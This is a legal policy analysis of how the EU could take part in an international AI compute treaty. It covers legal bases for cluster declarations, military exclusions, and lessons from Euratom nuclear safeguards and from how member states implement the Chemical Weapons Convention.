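Private companies transferred the passenger records, but the transfer fell outside the EU's data protection directive because it took place within "a framework established by the public authorities that relates to public security", according to the Court's press release, *The Court annuls the Council decision concerning the conclusion of an agreement* (2006).

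In 2020 the Court explained why it had reached different results. The old data protection directive excluded all processing for public security, whoever carried it out. The telecoms directive covered everything the companies did with the data, including what the state ordered them to do. The outcome depended largely on how each directive defined its limits. The AI Act's exclusion also applies whoever carries out the activity, so it resembles the broader exclusion in the old data protection directive. If Parliament and Council wanted a cluster law to reach private companies with military customers, they should exclude only clusters the state itself operates.

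The EU might be able to take part in a compute treaty even if the treaty were purely about security. Article 37 TEU allows it to conclude agreements under its foreign and security policy. It now also pursues security through other powers, including trade policy and the screening of foreign investments (Casolari 2023). The Court accepted an early version of this in 1995 (C-70/94). Germany had refused on security grounds to let a company export an industrial oven to Libya, and the Court held that the restriction was still a matter of trade policy.

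### Choosing a legal basis for a treaty with two aims

If the EU joined the treaty, the Council would have to decide whether to act under foreign and security policy, under trade and internal market powers, or under both. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Commission v Council (Accord avec le Kazakhstan)* (2018) that this choice must rest on objective factors, including the aim and content of the measure. If one purpose or component predominates and the other is incidental, the main one determines the legal basis. The Council must use more than one legal basis only if the measure has several purposes or components that are inextricably linked and none is incidental.

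Case C-244/17 concerned a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan. The Council had to settle the EU's position on some rules of procedure for the bodies that run the agreement. It added a foreign policy article to the legal basis, which required the governments to vote unanimously, and the Commission challenged this. The agreement included clauses on arms control, non-proliferation and exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. But most of its 287 articles concerned trade and development, and the few security clauses stated common aims without specifying how the parties would pursue them. The Court treated these clauses as incidental and annulled the Council's decision.

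The Council split a similar decision on an agreement with Armenia in two and adopted the security half unanimously. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled both halves (*The Court of Justice annuls the decisions of the Council*, 2021). The Court was willing to consider the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh as part of the context, but the agreement contained no specific measures to deal with it.

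These rulings make it harder to use a few security clauses to gain a veto over a trade agreement, but they would help the Commission much less with an AI treaty. Security is the reason for nearly every article in the MIRI draft, including the chip transfer rules, and the duties are concrete, with thresholds, deadlines and inspections. A lawyer for the Council would surely cite a 2016 case (C-263/14), in which the Court accepted a foreign policy basis for an agreement on handing captured pirates over to Tanzania because the agreement served mainly to support an EU naval operation.

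The Commission could reply that a treaty's content matters as well as its aim, and that an AI treaty mostly regulates what companies may do with commercial goods. It could also point out that the Council used only trade and internal market powers when it authorised member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty, although that decision covered only matters under the EU's exclusive competence. A full AI treaty seems most likely to rest on both foreign policy and trade powers. A narrower agreement on chip exports could probably rest on trade policy alone.

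### What a foreign policy basis would change

Any government could then block the EU from joining, because an agreement with a foreign policy component requires a unanimous vote in the Council. Under Article 31 TEU, a government can also abstain and formally declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that the decision binds the EU. If governments could do this for an AI treaty, the EU could owe the treaty body a complete register even though one of its member states had no duty to contribute to it. If the agreement fell exclusively under foreign policy, Parliament would have a right to information but no vote.

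The ban on legislative acts would matter more for operators. Under foreign policy alone, the Council could require all member states to keep a register, but it could not adopt an EU law requiring companies to report to it. Each state would have to pass its own law to do that. The EU's rules on arms exports have worked this way since 2008. They give member states eight common criteria for judging licence applications, but national authorities decide each one and do not always reach the same conclusion.

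The EU could avoid this by joining the treaty partly under foreign policy and regulating cluster operators under Article 114. It uses a similar division for economic sanctions, where the Council first takes a foreign policy decision and then adopts, under a separate article, a regulation that binds companies directly. Article 40 TEU would support this division for clusters, because using foreign policy for the treaty must not reduce Parliament's role in internal market law.

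The Court would also have less control. According to *A Question of Jurisdiction*, an article in the journal *European Papers*, the founding treaties let the Court rule on foreign policy only to enforce the boundary in Article 40 between foreign policy and the EU's other powers, and to review sanctions against particular people and companies. In a purely foreign policy arrangement, the Commission could not sue a member state for sending an incomplete register.

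In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted its powers more broadly. Relatives of people who had disappeared or died in Kosovo in 1999 sought compensation for failures by the EU's civilian mission there. The Court explained in *Common foreign and security policy (CFSP)* (2024) that EU courts can review foreign policy acts that are not directly linked to political or strategic choices. The courts could therefore examine the mission's choice of staff and the lack of legal aid, but not the resources that governments had given it. Verfassungsblog's *A Political Question Doctrine for the CFSP* (2024) criticises the test as ill-defined.

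For an AI treaty, the test would probably prevent a cloud company from challenging the decision to join, but the company might still be able to sue if EU officials handled its declaration carelessly. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is harder to classify because it looks like a technical detail but determines how many organisations the treaty covers.

### Four clusters

An ordinary commercial cluster is the easiest to classify. Suppose a company in Frankfurt runs 5,000 H100-equivalents for paying customers, none of them military. EU law could require the company to declare the cluster if the law met the conditions of Article 114. The remaining doubt, because of the airline ruling, is whether the declaration could be sent to a treaty body outside the EU.

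A defence ministry's own cluster is at the other extreme. France's defence ministry, for example, has had a classified supercomputer for military AI near Paris since 2025. The ministry does not sell computing time, so a duty to declare the machine would do little for the internal market. Running it is also the state's own activity, which the 2020 judgments distinguish from duties on companies. Even if an EU law applied, France could invoke Article 346 to withhold the details, so only France could put the machine on the treaty body's register.

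Ownership by a defence ministry may not always exempt a cluster from EU law. In a 2021 case from Slovenia (C-742/19), the Court held that EU limits on working time apply to soldiers in some of their ordinary duties, though not during operations or initial training. Similarly, an EU cluster law might cover a ministry's cluster that only calculated pensions or served a military hospital. The Commission probably would not risk a dispute with a government over such a cluster.

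The hardest case is a commercial cluster with a military tenant. A company in Rotterdam might own 2,000 H100-equivalents and rent 300 of them to the Dutch armed forces. By the reasoning of the 2020 judgments, EU law can require the company to declare all 2,000, because the duty falls on a private business. The treaty drafts do not require customers' names, so the declaration need not reveal which chips the armed forces use. The Netherlands could still object that disclosing the exact location would help an enemy. Article 346 would allow the Dutch authority to withhold the location from the EU if it could justify doing so. The article protects only member states, however, so the company would still have to report to the authority. If operators reported directly to an EU body, the Dutch government could not check the information first.

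Exempting chips rented to the military would create a loophole for small clusters. If an operator had three servers of eight H100s each and did not have to count a server rented to the navy, the other two would no longer exceed the threshold, and the whole cluster would go unregistered. The law should therefore require operators to count every chip, and protect military details in another way.

If the armed forces rented all 2,000 in Rotterdam, the company would no longer have anything to declare under an exclusion worded like the AI Act's, because the use would be exclusively military. A law that excluded only clusters operated by the state would still cover the cluster. Its coverage would be most doubtful if soldiers ran the machines themselves in a locked hall and the company supplied only the building and electricity. The Court would then probably treat the cluster as the state's own.

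Public research supercomputers belong to the state or the EU but serve mostly civilian purposes. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, bought it with Germany, so the EU could require a declaration in its contract with the research centre that runs the machine. The EU would need a law to require one for a purely national machine, such as the French research computer Jean Zay.

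EU law could probably cover Jean Zay under Article 114, even though its users are mostly academics who pay nothing. In 2003, the Court considered a rule that required Austrian public bodies to report their employees' salaries to the state's auditors (C-465/00). It held that a law based on what is now Article 114 can apply to situations that have no link of their own with free movement between member states. Military research would be the exception. If a defence laboratory used part of the machine, France could ask to keep that use secret, but it would have little reason to hide the computer itself, whose size and location are already public.

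### The remainder that only states can declare

If the AI treaty covered military clusters, the EU could not deliver a complete register by itself, however broad its own law was. The treaty body would need a list of military clusters from each member state that had any, in addition to the civilian register. Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap, since Euratom's checks do not cover material intended for defence.

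Chips could go unreported when they move from a company's declaration to a government's list. If the Rotterdam company sold 400 H100s to the Dutch defence ministry, it would remove them from its own declaration, and the ministry should add them to its list at the same time. The EU could not check the ministry's list, but it could require the seller to record the serial numbers and the date of the sale, without naming the site the chips went to. The treaty body could then compare this record with the Dutch list.

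Governments would also have an incentive to describe civilian clusters as military. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a case in which governments invoked national security very broadly to avoid EU oversight. A government that labeled a commercial cluster military might have to defend the label before the Court of Justice, which interprets security exceptions strictly. But the Commission would first have to learn that the cluster existed, and a cluster of a few hundred chips is easy to overlook.

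## How Euratom divides nuclear declarations

Nuclear operators in the EU send their declarations directly to the Commission, which forwards the data to an international inspectorate. They do this under the rules of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same members and main institutions as the EU but is a separate legal person with its own treaty, signed in 1957. Euratom's safeguards are checks that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Much of the system could serve as a model for cluster declarations, but some of the Commission's strongest powers come from the Euratom Treaty and have no equivalent in ordinary EU law.

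### A joint agreement under a states-only treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (the Agency). Only states can join the NPT, so Euratom is not a party. But Article III(4) allows states to conclude their safeguards agreements with the Agency individually or together with other states.

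European governments had asked for the joint option because they wanted to keep the Euratom system, according to an article by Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer, in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Euratom's safeguards were ten years older than the NPT. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, had insisted that its exports remain traceable and be used only for civilian purposes, and other governments wanted to prevent West Germany from building a bomb.

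Five of Euratom's six founding members signed the NPT but would not ratify it until Euratom and the Agency had reached a satisfactory agreement (Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*). The two organisations signed Agreement 78/164/Euratom, which the Agency calls INFCIRC/193, in April 1973, and it entered into force in February 1977. Its parties today are the Agency, Euratom and the 26 EU countries without nuclear weapons. A country that joins the EU must accede to the agreement separately. Latvia joined the EU in 2004, and its parliament passed the law needed to accede in May 2007 (Likumi.lv's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* (2007)).

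France has nuclear weapons, so the NPT does not oblige it to accept safeguards. It has a separate agreement with Euratom and the Agency, in force since 1981, which limits Agency inspections to certain civil installations. The Commission checks all civil nuclear material in France, because the Euratom Treaty does not distinguish between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

This structure would suit the MIRI draft, whose preamble follows the NPT. Negotiators could leave the AI treaty open to states only and add a clause like Article III(4). The member states would join the treaty, and the EU would join only a second agreement, on declarations and inspections. The EU would not need a vote in the treaty body. Euratom has had only observer status at the Agency since 1975, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2006), although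 it supplies the data for most of Europe. The disadvantage is that this structure could take a long time to set up, since the joint agreement took effect almost nine years after the NPT opened for signature.

In Ruling 1/78, which Belgium requested, the Court of Justice found that the member states could not join a draft convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage unless Euratom also took part. Some parts of the convention, such as prosecuting and extraditing offenders, belonged to the member states, but others fell within Euratom's powers. Mildenstein also cites the ruling for the principle that safeguards no longer fall within national sovereignty.

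The Court added that other parties did not need to know exactly how Euratom and its members divided the work, which was an internal matter and could change over time. A treaty body waiting for a register would be unlikely to accept not knowing who was responsible for what. The safeguards agreement is more helpful, because a protocol to it sets out which reports Euratom collects, what it sends to the Agency and how often.

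### One declaration, from operator to Agency

The European Commission set out the operators' duties in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which has applied since 6 July 2025. Suppose a company plans a nuclear fuel plant in Sweden and expects its first uranium on 1 October 2027.

The company sends a preliminary declaration to the Commission and Sweden as soon as it has settled the main design options. It must report the plant's owner, operator, location, purpose, type and capacity by the time it applies for a construction licence. A cluster declaration would contain much the same information.

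The full description of the plant is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives, so by 15 March 2027. The company fills in an electronic questionnaire about the building layout, the routes the uranium will take, the accounting system and the safety rules inspectors must follow. Commission inspectors have six months to send first comments or questions. The Commission gives the design information to the Agency, and the two examine it together.

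The Commission then consults the company and the Swedish government and issues a decision addressed to the company. The decision divides the plant into accounting areas, fixes the points where the company must measure material, and sets how and how often it must count its stock. The company proposes the dates of the counts in a yearly programme.

Once the uranium arrives, the company keeps accounts in grams. It reports each month's deliveries and shipments to the Commission by the 15th of the following month, even if nothing has changed. About once a year, it counts everything on site and sends the Commission the result within 30 days. The difference between the accounts and the count is called "material unaccounted for".

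The Commission adds the figures to its central accounts for all operators and sends the Agency a monthly report of changes. It also forwards the results of the yearly count. Agency inspectors can then compare these reports with the plant's own records and the material.

Sweden has little to do. The company must tell the Swedish authorities what it has sent to the Commission, but the authorities cannot stop or change the declaration. If a foreign company controls the plant, the plant's local management must carry out the duties. A similar rule would be useful for American cloud companies with data centres in Europe.

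Small users have lighter duties. The regulation measures their stocks in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material more useful for weapons. One effective kilogram is one kilogram of plutonium or 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%. H100-equivalents similarly convert different chips into one unit. A member state may ask to group its smallest users, such as laboratories, if together they hold no more than one effective kilogram. The national authority then supervises them and reports to the Commission for the whole group, listing each user's stock separately.

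Even Euratom's established system changes slowly. The Commission proposed the new regulation in December 2023 and adopted it in May 2025, after the Council approved it (European Commission (2025)). Operators will not have to use the new forms for accounting reports until October 2028. A cluster law would have to create the forms and get operators used to filling them in, and the MIRI draft allows 120 days for the first register.

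### What the member states declare themselves

The 1977 arrangement covers only material that operators have declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite regular Agency inspections, and the Agency responded in 1997 with a model for additional protocols that give it more information and wider access. Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the Agency signed one in September 1998. Parts of this protocol fall outside Euratom's powers, so the parties had to divide the new declarations between Euratom and the states. Article 2(a), as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1998), divides them item by item.

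| Who declares | What they declare to the Agency |
|---|---|
| Each state | (i) nuclear fuel research that it funds, authorises or controls and that uses no nuclear material; (ii) operational details that it has agreed with the Agency to supply; (iv) the scale of certain activities, such as making centrifuges; (ix) exports of listed equipment and materials, and imports on request; (x) its nuclear fuel plans for the next ten years |
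| Euratom | (v) uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium; (vi) larger stocks, exports and imports of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment; (vii) material exempt from safeguards |
| Both | (iii) every building on a nuclear site; (viii) the location and further processing of certain waste that is no longer under safeguards |

Broadly, Euratom reports what it can take from its accounts of nuclear material, while the states report on research, factories and future plans, which a ministry is more likely to know about. Most first declarations were due within 180 days, with updates by 15 May each year. States report their equipment exports every quarter.

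The shared items need more coordination. The member state appoints a representative for each nuclear site. The representative sends the Commission a description of all the site's buildings and updates it by 1 April each year, which leaves six weeks to correct mistakes before the Agency's deadline. Operators are responsible for the accuracy of the information on their installations, and the state is responsible for the information on buildings that contain no nuclear material.

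Under Annex III (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1999), a state may also entrust the Commission with implementing provisions that are the state's responsibility. The state informs the other parties in a "side letter", and the Commission confirms that it accepts. Neither the protocol nor the 2025 regulation lists the states that have done this. The arrangement doesn't change legal powers or responsibilities, so a state cannot use it to avoid responsibility for a missing declaration.

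A side letter would also be a practical option for clusters. Malta might have too few clusters to justify a specialised office, and could ask the Commission to prepare its register while remaining a party to the treaty. Each letter would have to be public so that the treaty body would know whether to send questions to Malta or to the Commission.

The protocol entered into force on 30 April 2004, more than five and a half years after signature. Under Article 17, it could not take effect until Euratom and all the states had notified the Agency that they had completed their own procedures, although any party could have offered to apply it provisionally before then. Some states needed new legislation, including Ireland, whose *Containment of Nuclear Weapons Act 2003* (Irish Statute Book, 2003) came five years after it signed.

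An AI treaty should not copy this rule. If its second agreement took effect separately for each member state, a delay in one country's parliament would leave a gap in the register, but the other 26 countries could still declare their clusters.

### Inspectors and penalties

Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty allows Commission inspectors to enter all relevant places at any time, look at the data and question the people who work with the material. The Commission must consult a member state before an inspector's first visit there, but not before later ones. The state's officials may accompany the inspector if they do not delay the inspection. The treaty does not require advance notice, though the Commission usually gives it. It carried out 82 inspections with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021.

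If someone refuses inspectors entry, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The national authorities must then secure access, so even Euratom depends on the member states' police.

Article 83 allows the Commission to penalise operators directly. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial help, place the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. The article does not provide for fines. Mildenstein counts eight decisions under it between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings, including one to a Spanish engineering school. The other was a 1990 decision to place the German fuel manufacturer Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration, which the company challenged and lost (C-308/90).

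With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether operators comply well or the Commission prefers to settle problems quietly. The harsher penalties would be a poor fit for computing. Putting a university under administration for failing to report 17 H100s would be excessive, and a fine would be enough.

The Commission can also act faster against member states than it can under ordinary EU law. If a state breaches the safeguards rules, the Commission sets a deadline for it to comply and can then go to the Court without the formal exchange of letters that ordinary EU law requires.

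### Two inspectorates in one plant

The Agency must take account of how effective the Euratom system is, but it does not have to accept the Commission's claims. It makes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. At first, Agency inspectors observed Commission inspectors at work, in equal numbers, and joined them in mixed teams at the most sensitive plants. Mildenstein reports that this arrangement led to systematic duplication and unnecessary costs.

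In 1992 the two sides agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", based on the principle of "one job, one person". They also began to share equipment, laboratory analysis and training. A former head of the Commission's safeguards directorate, whom Sudakovova quotes, says the change significantly reduced the work of both inspectorates.

Some friction remains, mostly over short-notice inspections. For one type of random inspection, the Agency gives the Commission only 24 to 48 hours' notice, although Commission inspectors must take part. The Commission therefore keeps inspectors on standby, which works only if the Agency supplies enough information. The Agency has also carried out some unannounced inspections without telling the Commission beforehand. Mildenstein, in her article for the Nuclear Energy Agency, considers it legally doubtful to apply "one job, one person" by leaving Euratom out. Her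 employer has an obvious interest in that view, but the agreement does describe most routine inspections as joint work.

Member states also resisted the Agency's broad right under the agreement to carry out "special inspections" outside the usual places, so strongly that the Agency has rarely used it.

An AI treaty body would probably want its own checks too, because the United States and China would be unlikely to rely on EU officials alone. Operators could then face two teams of inspectors, or three if the national authority sent one. Under the Additional Protocol's sensible notice rule for wider access, the Agency normally notifies the state at least 24 hours ahead, and Euratom at the same time if nuclear material is involved. Two hours' notice can be enough at a site where Agency inspectors are already working.

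### Material for defence

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty excludes material intended for defence from safeguards once it is being specially processed for that use or the armed forces have stored it in a military establishment. The exclusion matters mainly in France, the only EU member state with nuclear weapons. According to Mildenstein, all nuclear material in the other 26 member states remains under Euratom safeguards.

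The Court went further in Case C-61/03. The British defence ministry was dismantling a small reactor at a naval college in Greenwich, and the Commission demanded information about the waste under a different article, which contains no exception for defence. In 2005 the Court ruled that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. If even this treaty excludes military uses, the EU has little prospect of making a defence ministry declare its computing clusters.

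Under the European Commission regulation, French plants that handle civil and military material together must still declare their technical characteristics, with exceptions for national security, and account for all the civil material. France and the Commission agree on the procedures for material and installations that France may assign to defence.

This could work for the company in Rotterdam that rents part of its cluster to the Dutch armed forces. The company would declare the cluster, and the Commission and the Netherlands would agree in advance which rooms or records inspectors could not see. But a cloud company may move a customer's work between servers within minutes, so the agreement would have to cover the whole building rather than particular machines. This differs from a nuclear plant, which can keep military uranium physically separate and account for it by weight.

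### Why chips are harder to supervise than uranium

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. A plant that processes uranium powder always has some measurement error, which may explain a small amount of unaccounted-for material. If a data centre starts the year with 5,000 H100s, buys 400 and sells 250, it should have 5,150. If inspectors find 5,138, then 12 are missing, and the operator should be able to identify them by serial number.

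But a correct chip count would not establish whether the chips form a covered cluster. Under the MIRI draft, that depends partly on how their operator has connected them and whether they run workloads together. An engineer can turn two small clusters into one large one by changing the network, without moving any chips. By contrast, the category of uranium depends on its composition, which takes an enrichment plant or a reactor to change.

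Nuclear operators are also easier to find than operators of small computing clusters. They need a licence before they build, so the authorities know who should file a declaration, and nuclear material often leaves traces that inspectors can detect in soil or water samples. A small cluster needs no such licence and fits in an ordinary office. Even with its advantages, Euratom mainly checks declared material and does not routinely look for undeclared activities. An AI treaty would need sales records and other sources from the start to find undeclared clusters.

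Computing equipment may also have more in common with centrifuges than with uranium. The Additional Protocol leaves declarations about making and exporting centrifuges to the states. Under Annex III, each state reports even the listed equipment it transfers to other member states, but only after the transfer, which needs no approval. A government that wanted states to handle cluster declarations themselves could cite these rules. The Commission could answer that operators of enrichment plants describe their equipment to it, and that operators of data centres should do the same.

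Under Euratom rules, operators give the Commission advance notice of larger shipments of nuclear material to or from countries outside the EU, or between France and another member state. A shipment from Belgium to the Netherlands needs no such notice, and both operators include it in their monthly reports. Applying these rules to servers moving between the two countries would be much lighter than the MIRI draft's requirement of 14 days' notice and approval.

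### What ordinary EU law could copy

A regulation under Article 114 TFEU could reproduce much of the reporting system without relying on the Euratom Treaty. It could require operators to declare clusters directly to the Commission, with a copy to the national authority. It could also set a standard electronic form, require monthly updates and a yearly count, make local managers responsible for foreign-owned clusters, and allow the Commission to send the data to the treaty body under strict confidentiality rules. Euratom's treatment of small users would suit universities particularly well. A Belgian authority could file one declaration for all the small academic clusters in the country, with a separate line for the one in Leuven.

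Euratom also has a useful rule for the first register: when a country joins the EU, its nuclear operators have 30 days to report everything they hold. Chip owners could probably meet the same deadline, since most keep purchase records. The authorities would then have 90 days to check the figures before the MIRI draft's deadline. This assumes the law and forms were ready when the treaty entered into force.

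The EU could also inspect companies and fine them, as its securities agency, ESMA, can already do with credit rating agencies under a regulation based on Article 114. If a company kept the inspectors out, the EU would depend on national authorities, as it does in competition cases. Ordinary legislation could not give the President of the Court of Justice the power to order an inspection within three days, because only the founding treaties can give the Court new kinds of cases.

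The same is true of the direct route to the Court against a member state. If a national authority stopped sending data, the Commission would have to complete the usual preliminary stage before suing, although it could set short deadlines. It could then ask for an interim order, which the Court sometimes grants within days or weeks.

The power to take away material would also be difficult to transfer to chips. Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the EU, while companies have the right to use them. The EU does not own companies' chips, so confiscating them would interfere with private property and need a much stronger justification than a late report.

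The Commission adopted the 2025 regulation with the Council's approval but without a vote in Parliament, as the Euratom Treaty provides. A cluster law under Article 114 would need the approval of both Parliament and the Council, and they could leave only the forms and technical details to the Commission. Giving the Commission the other powers it has under Euratom would require amending the founding treaties, and all 27 member states would have to ratify the change.

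## How 27 national authorities implement the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 27 national governments act as intermediaries between chemical operators and the international inspectors, as the Commission does for nuclear operators under Euratom. The Convention bans chemical weapons and obliges its 193 parties to report on civilian chemicals that could be used to make them. Only states can join, so the EU is not a party, but all its member states are. Each has its own implementing law and its own national authority, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

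The member states could implement an AI treaty's declaration duty the way they implement the Chemical Weapons Convention's, without new EU law, and could include their armed forces. Trade between member states would be the weakest point, because exporting and importing countries often report different figures for the same chemicals.

### What each government has to do

Article VI of the Convention requires each party to declare certain chemicals and the plants that make or use them. Article VII requires each party to apply the Convention's bans to people and companies through its own criminal law, and to designate a national authority as the contact point for the OPCW and other parties. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a guide for these authorities, a new party's first declarations are due 30 days after the Convention enters into force for it.

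That is a quarter of the time in the MIRI draft, but governments had more than four years to prepare, from the signing of the Convention in January 1993 until it took effect in April 1997. Some were late anyway, including the United States, which did not deliver its industrial declarations until 2000.

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, with stricter checks on those that pose a greater risk, as the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain industrial chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. Parties must also declare plants that produce large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to making weapons. These plants made up 4,617 of the 5,502 declarable facilities that the OPCW (2025) counted worldwide at the end of 2024.

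The Handbook gives these thresholds for declaring a plant:

| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, a hallucinogen in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg |
| Weapon ingredients in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes |
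| Other organic chemicals | Production | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |

### One company's declaration

Suppose a company in Leverkusen, Germany, made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. Manufacturers use this liquid in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 2 of the Convention sets a reporting threshold of 1 tonne for it, so the company must report its plant to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA).

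A plant must be reported if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. If the company had made 2 tonnes in 2024 and nothing since, it would still have to report the plant for 2026. A similar rule for clusters would keep an operator on the register for some time after it split up its machines, making it harder to leave just before an inspection.

BAFA checks the report and adds the company's figures to Germany's national totals. The OPCW must receive Germany's declaration for 2026 by 31 March 2027, 90 days after the end of the year, so companies have to report to BAFA earlier. Germany must also declare planned production. If the company intended to make thiodiglycol in 2027, Germany had to tell the OPCW by 2 November 2026. If the company adds production to its plans later, Germany must declare it at least five days before production starts.

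The OPCW provides software that lets companies enter their data for the national authority and encrypts the finished declaration. A treaty body for AI could do the same. The 27 governments would then not each have to develop a system within 120 days, and they would all submit their registers in the same format.

The OPCW may inspect the Leverkusen plant because its output exceeds a second threshold, which is 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol. It must give Germany at least 48 hours' notice, and German officials accompany the inspectors. Nobody from the Commission takes part. Two thresholds would also suit an AI treaty. Every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents could declare them, while only sites with more than, say, 1,000 would face routine inspections.

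OPCW inspectors rarely visit most plants. In 2024 they inspected 137 of the 4,441 plants open to inspection in the category of other organic chemicals. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 32 years. Between inspections, the reliability of a plant's declaration depends on the national authority's own checks.

### Three national laws

Germany passed its implementing act in 1994 and added an ordinance with detailed reporting duties in 1996. The Foreign Office is the official national authority, but companies deal with BAFA, which also issues licences for sensitive chemicals and accompanies OPCW inspectors to industrial sites. At military sites, a verification centre of the German armed forces accompanies the inspectors.

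Ireland's national authority under its Chemical Weapons Act of 1997 is the Health and Safety Authority, which supervises working conditions. Its inspectors already visit chemical plants, so they may notice one that has not filed a declaration.

The Netherlands, whose act dates from 1995, has companies report to the customs service's central office for imports and exports in Groningen, although the foreign ministry is responsible for the Convention. Dutch law treats breaches as economic offences, which public prosecutors can take to a criminal court. In Germany, a late report is usually an administrative offence punishable by a fine.

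The Convention requires all three countries to make companies supply the same data and admit the same OPCW inspectors. But a company with plants in all three would file with an export control agency, a workplace safety regulator and a customs office, each with its own forms and domestic deadlines.

Among these authorities, customs offices know about trade and safety regulators know about buildings. No existing regulator is an obvious choice for clusters, because none both visits data centres and understands how operators network their chips. An export control agency would probably know most about the chips themselves. Governments might also choose the telecoms regulator or the authority that already applies the AI Act.

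### Complete laws, late declarations

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists all 27 EU countries among the 130 parties, out of 193, as having laws that cover all the "initial measures", such as definitions, bans, penalties and reports on transfers. Another 27 parties, none of them in the EU, have reported no implementing law, 28 years after the Convention took effect.

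This evidence is weaker than it looks because the OPCW relies on what governments report about themselves, and because the initial measures are only the minimum for a country with no declarable plants. A country with a chemical industry needs further rules, for example on inspectors' access to plants, and the *Overview* does not rate each country on those.

National laws can also fall behind the treaty. In 2019 the parties added new nerve agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. By July 2025, only 82 parties had confirmed that their national law reflected the change. Eight of the 29 countries in the "Western European and other" group and 11 of the 23 in the Eastern European group had not confirmed this. Both groups include countries outside the EU, such as Canada and Russia, so the share of EU countries that had not confirmed may be smaller.

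The delay depends partly on how parliaments draft their laws. Some countries copied the Convention's list of chemicals into their own legislation and have to amend it every time the list changes. Others refer to the Convention's list, so their law can change with it. The drafters of a national cluster law should refer to the treaty's threshold instead of copying "16 H100-equivalents" into the text, so that an emergency change would apply without a vote in parliament. However, some constitutions limit such references, especially in criminal law.

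Annual declarations are often late. Of the 102 parties that reported on their past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW, which does not name them. Mistakes are also common. After 108 of its 200 industrial inspections that year, the OPCW recommended adding information to the declarations. Errors in declarations also led inspectors, on three occasions, to a plant that was not open to inspection.

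A late declaration has few consequences. Under a 2007 decision, a government that expects to miss the deadline should warn the OPCW and say whether it wants help. This leniency is sensible for a small country with two officials in charge of chemicals. An AI treaty body could hardly be as lenient, because its register would be due every 90 days and a training run might be over by the time a late declaration arrived.

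### Why the transfer figures do not match

Each party must report once a year how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each other country. The OPCW then compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. For 2023, parties reported 807 transfers above the declaration thresholds, and the figures for 567 of them (70%) did not match. In these cases, either only one country declared the trade or the two figures differed by more than the threshold. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports a similar share for 2019, with mismatches in 581 of 817 transfers.

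Trade between EU member states counts as well. In a 2008 decision that the WTO quotes, the parties defined an import as the physical movement of chemicals into one party's territory from another's. If the company in Leverkusen sends 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Rotterdam, Germany must report an export and the Netherlands an import. But the lorry does not stop at a customs post, and neither the seller nor the buyer files a customs declaration.

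The national authorities have to get their figures from companies, and they differ in which transfers they ask about. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), some countries ask about every transfer, however small, while others ask only about those above a certain weight. The Convention's thresholds apply to a country's total trade in a chemical, so a country that applies them to each company separately will miss the small traders. In the OPCW's example, one country reports exporting 1.2 tonnes to another, which reports importing 2.6 tonnes.

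Mixtures cause similar problems. The Convention lets countries ignore mixtures that contain 30% or less of certain chemicals, but a country may set a stricter limit. If the exporting country counts mixtures above 10% and the importing country counts only those above 30%, the first might report 25.8 tonnes and the second 21 tonnes for the same trade, even though both followed the rules.

Other mismatches come from errors or differences in timing. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears under different years in the two countries' records. Officials sometimes name a country that the goods only passed through, or overlook goods in a free port. They also misread punctuation, since "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in Germany and fifteen hundred in Ireland.

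EU trade statistics fill only part of the gap. Companies must report their trade with other member states to a system called Intrastat only if its yearly value exceeds a threshold that each country sets. A small trader could sell 30 tonnes of a cheap Schedule 3 chemical and stay below that threshold. Intrastat's product codes also do not identify every chemical on the Convention's lists.

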